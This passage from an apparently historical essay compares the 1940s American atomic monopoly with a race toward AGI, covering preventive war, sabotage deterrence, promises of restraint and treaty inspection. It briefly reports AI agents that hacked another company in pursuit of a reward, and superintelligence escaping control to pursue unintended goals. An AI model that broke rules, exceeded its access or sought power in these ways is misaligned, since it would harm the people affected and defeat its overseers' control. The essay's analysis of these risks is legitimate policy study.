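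People were much more willing to use atomic bombs in a war that had already begun. In January 1951, 67 per cent told Gallup that in an all-out war with Russia the United States should drop an atomic bomb first, and 20 per cent said only if attacked with one. They were more cautious about a smaller war. In August 1950, Gallup found 60 per cent against using the bomb in Korea. That December, after China had entered the war, Gallup asked an open-ended question about what the United States should do if the Chinese kept sending troops. According to Frog in Well's *1950 Gallup Poll on Chinese Troops in Korea* (2006), 26 per cent suggested using the bomb if necessary, though not on Russia, and 2 per cent wanted to attack Russia.

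Silverstone regrets that the pollsters never asked people why they rejected preventive war. Respondents may have thought it wrong, feared losing their own cities, or hoped that events would make it unnecessary. The sociologist Samuel Stouffer found similarly mixed attitudes in a survey that The Harvard Crimson reported in 1955. An overwhelming majority would fight the Russians as a last resort, but 61 per cent wanted to try talking to them. None of these questions concerned an ultimatum on atomic control. The closest was an April 1954 question about outlawing atomic and hydrogen weapons, to which 69 per cent replied that the United States should keep trying for an agreement but accept none without strict inspection.

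A large majority of Americans in favor of war could have given a president and Congress political support to risk American lives, and Congress had the constitutional power to declare war. But that majority could not have released the United States from the UN Charter, or consented for the French and Germans whose countries the Soviet army would have invaded, or for the people who would have been bombed. Public consent was also difficult to combine with surprise. Eisenhower saw that Congress could hardly meet, debate and vote on a preventive war in secret. An ultimatum had one advantage over a surprise attack, which was that Congress could have debated and voted on it openly, although the debate would have given Moscow time to prepare.

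## What writers on AI have drawn from the episode

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) think one country could gain a lead comparable to the American atomic monopoly. The lead would be in artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at most mental work, or in superintelligence, which would be far more capable still. The leading country would have to decide whether to use its advantage, and its rivals whether to attack first. Several of these writers look to the 1940s for guidance.

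### Whether the monopoly was a decisive advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would happen if one AI project got far ahead of the rest. He called a lead large enough for complete world domination a decisive strategic advantage, and used the American atomic monopoly as an example when considering whether a government would exploit such a lead. He suggested that the United States could have built up its arsenal and then threatened or carried out a first strike on any country that started an atomic programme. A milder option was to use its bombs as a bargaining chip to obtain a strong international government without a veto. He named Russell and von Neumann as supporters of the first option and the Baruch Plan as an attempt at the second.

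People did propose both preventive war and imposed atomic control, but grouping Russell with von Neumann obscures the fact that Russell wanted to issue an ultimatum first, while von Neumann favored attacking without one. A bigger problem is that by the time the United States had built enough bombs for a serious offensive, the Soviet Union was about to test its own.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how a country leading in AI might reassure its rivals, defines a decisive strategic advantage more strictly, as the ability to get one's way across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. The atomic monopoly met neither condition, since it did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading Berlin and it lasted four years. By this definition, American leaders never had a decisive advantage, so their restraint is poor evidence of what a government would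 do with one. It therefore gives little support to Bostrom's view that human governments might hold back from using such an advantage because they dislike risk, get confused or cannot coordinate.

Nobody knows whether AI could provide such an advantage. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon, one of the contributors, doubts that it could defeat a well-prepared nuclear power. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its systems off networks, and the attacker could never test its plan in real conditions. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less sure that people can judge, and compare humans guessing what a superintelligence could do with gorillas wondering how humans might defeat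 them. Their comparison is a reason to be uncertain, but it doesn't show that a disarming strike is likely.

### The lessons of 2021

Zaidi and Dafoe wrote their history partly with AI in mind and drew nine lessons from it. They argue that radical schemes for control can become official policy, that supporters of these schemes have different motives, and that the support of hard-headed realists may be essential. Technical experts can shape the proposals, although opponents will call them naive about politics. Zaidi and Dafoe also expect secrecy and public opinion to matter greatly, and governments to muddle through rather than follow a grand strategy. The last two lessons are that a workable agreement is hard to reach and that trying to reach one carries risks.

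The record supports most of these lessons. Groves, for example, backed the American offer partly because a Soviet refusal would justify whatever the United States did next, and Truman pursued atomic diplomacy for more than a year without knowing how few bombs he had. But the lessons describe American policymaking better than Soviet policymaking, because Zaidi and Dafoe had much less historical work on the Soviet side to draw on.

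They also listed ways in which the 1940s differ from the present, and some of these differences have shrunk since 2021. They thought great-power relations were much less zero-sum than in 1946. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI, and Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump saying that whoever wins AI wins. They find that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so the shift toward zero-sum competition is clearer on the American side.

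Zaidi and Dafoe also thought that accidents with AI might seem too subtle or fantastic to worry governments. By October 2026 Rendall and colleagues could cite investigations of an incident in which agents built by OpenAI hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. They treat it as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of a reward. The incident makes the danger easier to explain to a politician, but it is a far weaker demonstration than Hiroshima, which showed everyone what the bomb could do before the talks on control began.

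### Which side would attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, ask whether AGI could tempt states into preventive war. Their framework has four variables, which Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, sets out in his newsletter:

- the kind of shift in power that a state expects;
- how well the available preventive measures would work;
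- what those measures would cost;
- how certain a clash with the rival seems, including a clash over excessive demands once the rival is stronger.

The framework also fits the argument of the 1940s, though this is an inference. Nearly everyone expected a large shift in power when the Soviet Union got the bomb. Russell and Kennan disagreed mainly about whether a clash was coming. The Harmon committee's report bears on whether an attack would have worked, since the air force could not find the Soviet atomic plants. The main drawback of an attack was the likely loss of Western Europe. People who wanted an attack said a lot about the shift in power and the coming clash, but much less about whether an attack would work or what harm it would bring.

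Clark (2025) reports in *Import AI 430* that the RAND research finds the risk of preventive war is highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, and that whoever gets it first will keep the lead. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that falls behind has time to catch up and less reason to fight. Clark sees an awkward choice for people who advise governments, because convincing leaders that AI will be immensely powerful could also make them more willing to attack. Beliefs about the bomb had a similar but milder effect in 1946, when Groves had no reason to press for an attack on Soviet atomic plants because he thought the Soviet bomb was still far off.

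Burdette and Demelash conclude that war over AGI is unlikely. They think a state would be more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly than to prevent one, and the later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. The atomic case is consistent with this, because the serious discussion of preventive war took place in the country that had the bomb. One likely reason is that the leader can expect its new weapons to make an attack easier, while a state that is behind would have to act before the danger was obvious. But the United States did not attack, so the episode shows only which side seriously considered it.

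Patell and Guest worry about the opposite case, in which other countries attack the United States to stop it getting too far ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against Racing to AGI*, think this especially plausible if the leader cannot credibly promise not to use AGI for domination, which is the commitment problem again. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons for doubt. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and cyberattacks might not destroy a rival's programme. The two leading countries, the United States and China, also both have nuclear weapons, which is a large difference from 1946. But Rendall and colleagues note that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and think a government might do so again if a rival's AI was visibly improving itself very quickly. The two countries could also fight over Taiwan anyway, where most of the world's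 advanced chips are made.

A government would also have trouble knowing when it was about to fall behind. AI capabilities are harder to measure than planes and missiles, which can be counted, and Rendall and colleagues expect rivals to reach different conclusions about who is stronger. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* predicts that China will track American progress closely, partly through espionage, but adds that many influential people in China doubt that the current kind of AI will lead to superintelligence, so they might see the evidence and still not be alarmed. In the 1940s, American officials were wrong by years about when the Soviet Union would have a bomb, but the first Soviet test settled the question, and AI may never provide as clear a signal.

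Even a mistaken belief about a technology could start a war. Karl Mueller, a RAND strategist, points out in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that leaders act on what they think a technology can do. Sarah Kreps argues there that the main danger is the long, uncertain period before AGI, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, another contributor, replies in effect that speed makes companies and countries cut corners. Kreps's worry has some historical support, since American planners in 1946 badly overestimated even their own country's arsenal.

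### Sabotage and the nuclear comparison

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the great powers should deter one another from seizing a monopoly on superintelligence. If one state made an aggressive bid for dominance, the others would sabotage its AI projects by covertly interfering with the training of its systems or physically attacking its data centres. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that kept the nuclear powers from attacking one another.

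Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the comparison gets the Cold War backwards. Nuclear deterrence worked because neither side could strike first and escape retaliation, whereas the new proposal depends on each side being ready to strike first. He also doubts that the threat is credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, and nobody can say how much progress should trigger an attack. A state that reached superintelligence before its rivals acted might also be able to stop them from acting.

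His criticism of the comparison seems right. The proposal is closer to the rule Groves described in 1946, of destroying an untrusted power's atomic plants early. It also has the wasting-asset problem, because rivals have a reason to act early if sabotage might stop working once the leader gets far enough ahead. But unlike an atomic offensive in the 1940s, which could have killed millions, covert interference with a computer system need not kill anyone.

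Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, watch each other closely, keep roughly level in AI, and make their societies harder to damage. He admits that there is too little trust for the promises to work alone. He also assumes that superintelligence will come gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment gives one side total dominance, and his plan would be much weaker if he is wrong. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly want the United States to be able to survive whatever happens on the way to AGI, whether or not it wins the race. This is close to Brodie's 1946 advice to protect the ability to retaliate. But Brodie's method needed a weapon that could deter an attacker even in small numbers, and it is not clear what the AI equivalent would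 be.

### Promising not to use a lead

Patell and Guest ask how the United States, as the leader in AI, could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, which they call "trampling" them. They see two obstacles to giving that assurance.

One lesson concerns the power-shift problem. A country's promise may be believable today because the country would lose more than it gained by breaking it, but a large lead in AI could change that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country would gain 20 by breaking a promise and lose 30 in trade and reputation, so it keeps the promise. If AI raises the gain to 200, a loss of 30 no longer deters it, and the loss may also shrink because a much richer and stronger country has less to fear from others. Spending money now to show goodwill does not help much, because a country that secretly plans to dominate its rivals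 has even more to gain from keeping them calm and will spend at least as much as an honest one.

The other obstacle is the type-shift problem. Even a sincere government's leaders may change their minds or lose office, and holding overwhelming power may change what they want. Evidence of their intentions today is therefore a poor guide to intentions in five or ten years.

The American offer of 1946 had both problems, though this is an inference, since Patell and Guest do not discuss the offer. The Baruch Plan left the disposal of American bombs until last, after the Soviet Union had revealed its uranium and given up its own bomb programme. By then the United States would have had more to gain from keeping its bombs than when it made the promise. The stages would have taken years, and Truman faced an election in 1948. Soviet leaders would also have had good reason to wonder what the Americans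 intended, since the Americans had not agreed among themselves to destroy the bombs at all.

Patell and Guest suggest several remedies, some of which have rough precedents in the 1940s. The United States could place valuable assets where it would lose them if it broke its word. For example, it could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control, use them remotely, and let that country seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report also proposed spreading important plants among several countries, though its purpose was to let the others respond to a seizure. The voluntary step that Groves and Bush recommended in November 1945 would also have had the leading country limit itself first.

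A stronger remedy would make trampling impossible instead of expensive, for example by building AI systems that always refuse to help with it. Patell and Guest acknowledge that developers cannot yet make systems refuse reliably, and that anyone with a copy of the model can cheaply undo such training. The denatured atomic fuel of 1946 had a similar weakness, and Baruch came to think people had put too much faith in it. In both cases, other countries would have to trust that nobody had secretly reversed the safeguard.

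Patell and Guest think credible restraint is very difficult in the hardest case, where rivals are sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage. They are more hopeful if rivals doubt that such an advantage is possible, that America will get one, or that it would want to use it. A modest reassurance might then be enough to keep a rival from deciding on war. The Soviet Union in 1946 fit neither case. It had little such doubt, since it knew that the bomb worked and who had it, but the American lead was also smaller than in the hardest case.

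### Terms offered from a position of strength

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, proposed that a coalition of democracies should gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even if only temporarily. The coalition would secure its chip supply and slow its adversaries' access to chips. It would then use AI to gain military superiority while sharing the benefits with countries that supported its strategy, until its opponents were better off accepting the same bargain than competing.

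Amodei compared the offer of benefits to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 programme for sharing civilian atomic technology. Vermeer (2024) reports in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* that this programme probably sped up the spread of nuclear weapons, although it also produced many important parts of the system that now limits them. Amodei's plan as a whole is closer to the alliance Russell described in December 1947, without his threat of war. A country that declined the offer would still face a militarily superior coalition and could reasonably feel threatened.

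The 1940s suggest two difficulties for this plan. If Holloway is right, the American atomic monopoly made Soviet leaders less willing to compromise. Control of an essential material also delayed the Soviet Union for less time than the United States and Britain expected. Groves claimed a near-monopoly of uranium in 1945, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. A coalition that relied on controlling advanced chips could similarly overestimate how long its lead would last, although chips may be much harder to replace than uranium ore.

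The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, a campaign group, wants an international treaty on AI as far-reaching as the Baruch Plan of 1946. Such a treaty could repeat the quarrel over that plan if its supporters copied not only the international authority over the most dangerous work but also an order of steps fixed by the leading country. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes in more detail a treaty with an international authority. The treaty would halt the development of superintelligence, perhaps for decades, and restrict some research.

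The table puts the same questions to each proposal. The answers are partly inferences, because the proposals do not all address them directly.

| Proposal | Who sets the terms | Who gives up what first | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | The United States, with a friendly majority | The Soviet Union gives up control of its uranium; American bombs go last | The Soviet Union, which would remain exposed to American bombs |
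| Amodei's coalition | The leading democracies | Opponents stop competing; the coalition then shares the benefits | Anyone, at the price of exclusion and a stronger opponent |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Each power decides what it will not tolerate | The leader gives up its bid for a monopoly | The leader, if it can survive the sabotage |
| Restraint by the leader | The leader, which must satisfy its rivals | The leader gives up assets or freedom of action | Rivals, by not believing it |
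| Treaty against superintelligence | The United States and China, at least | Both stop dangerous development together | Either of them |

Restraint is the only approach that requires the strongest country to move first, and it is the closest to what Stimson proposed in September 1945. A treaty under which both sides stop together looks fairer than the Baruch Plan, but it could still favour one side. It would preserve whatever lead existed when it began, and the side that was behind would notice this.

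### Companies, ordinary uses and inspection

Governments owned the atomic programmes of the 1940s, while private companies are building the most advanced AI. A government that signed a treaty giving up the technology would also have to pass laws binding the companies. Patell and Guest think the difference in ownership matters less than it seems. The American government already buys AI from the leading companies for military use, and other governments may assume the connection is closer than it is. Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go, as a sign of American state power. So private ownership may not reassure a rival, even if it makes it harder for the American government to make promises.

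AI also has far more everyday uses than atomic energy had in 1946. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report could propose giving all the dangerous work to an international authority because there was hardly any atomic power industry to take over. AI is already used throughout the economy, so a similar authority would have to take control of businesses that millions of people use.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because civilian and military systems are often identical and inspectors would need access to both military and commercial secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to enforce standards, such as distinctive hardware, that would make military AI recognisable. The consultants of 1946 had the same aim when they proposed treating any national uranium mine as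 a violation, whatever its purpose. Such a rule would be harder to apply to AI, because a general system can help with research that someone else turns into a weapon.

Inspectors would have to establish that the AI systems they knew about were safe, and that no dangerous ones existed in secret. The second task resembles the search for hidden uranium mines. Vermeer thinks a system like the one for nuclear technology could suit AI if AI threatens serious and widespread harm, takes large resources to build, and depends on physical assets that inspectors can monitor. Large data centres and advanced chips fit this description for now. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* concentrates its controls on training new systems, and warns that new ways of getting more out of existing ones would seriously threaten the agreement. Monitoring how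 people run existing systems would be more intrusive.

Blackett's 1948 objection that inspection would reveal targets could also apply to AI. If rivals are threatening to sabotage each other's data centres, a list of data centres would also serve as a list of targets. A treaty based on inspection would therefore conflict with a policy of deterrence by sabotage.

### Danger from the technology itself

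Rendall and colleagues think that AI, unlike an atomic bomb, might turn against the government that made it, and they add this to the older dangers of losing a race and starting a war. They think that if a superintelligence pursued goals its makers had not intended, people probably could not stop it, and it would matter little which country had built it. How likely this is remains controversial. In a 2023 survey they cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

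An example with invented numbers shows how this danger changes the problem. Each country values getting superintelligence first and keeping control of it at 100, and a rival doing so at 20. If both hold back, each gets 70. If anyone loses control, both get nothing. If both race, each has an even chance of winning.

| What the two countries do | Value to one country if the chance of losing control is 10% | Value if the chance is 50% |
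|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 70 | 70 |
| Only it races | 90 | 50 |
| Only its rival races | 18 | 10 |
| Both race | 54 | 30 |

At 10 per cent, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. At 50 per cent, a country should race only if it expects its rival to race. The change comes at 30 per cent. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the situation at 50 per cent a trust dilemma and think a race to superintelligence would be one. In their view, the beliefs that make people want to win such a race also imply that racing is extremely dangerous.

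A trust dilemma offers better conditions for an agreement than existed in 1946, when each government had reason to want the bomb even if the other gave it up. Each therefore needed protection against a rival that would gain by cheating. In a trust dilemma, neither side gains by cheating, and each mainly needs to know that the other is holding back. Inspection would still matter, but it might not have to be perfect.

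All this depends on whether leaders believe the chance of losing control is high. A government that puts it at 5 per cent is in much the same position as Truman and Stalin, even if the true figure is 50. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. In September 2026 the two governments announced a dialogue on AI. The closest atomic parallel is probably the Moscow conference of December 1945, where Byrnes and Stalin agreed to set up a commission before either side had proposed detailed terms. The serious disagreements began six months later.
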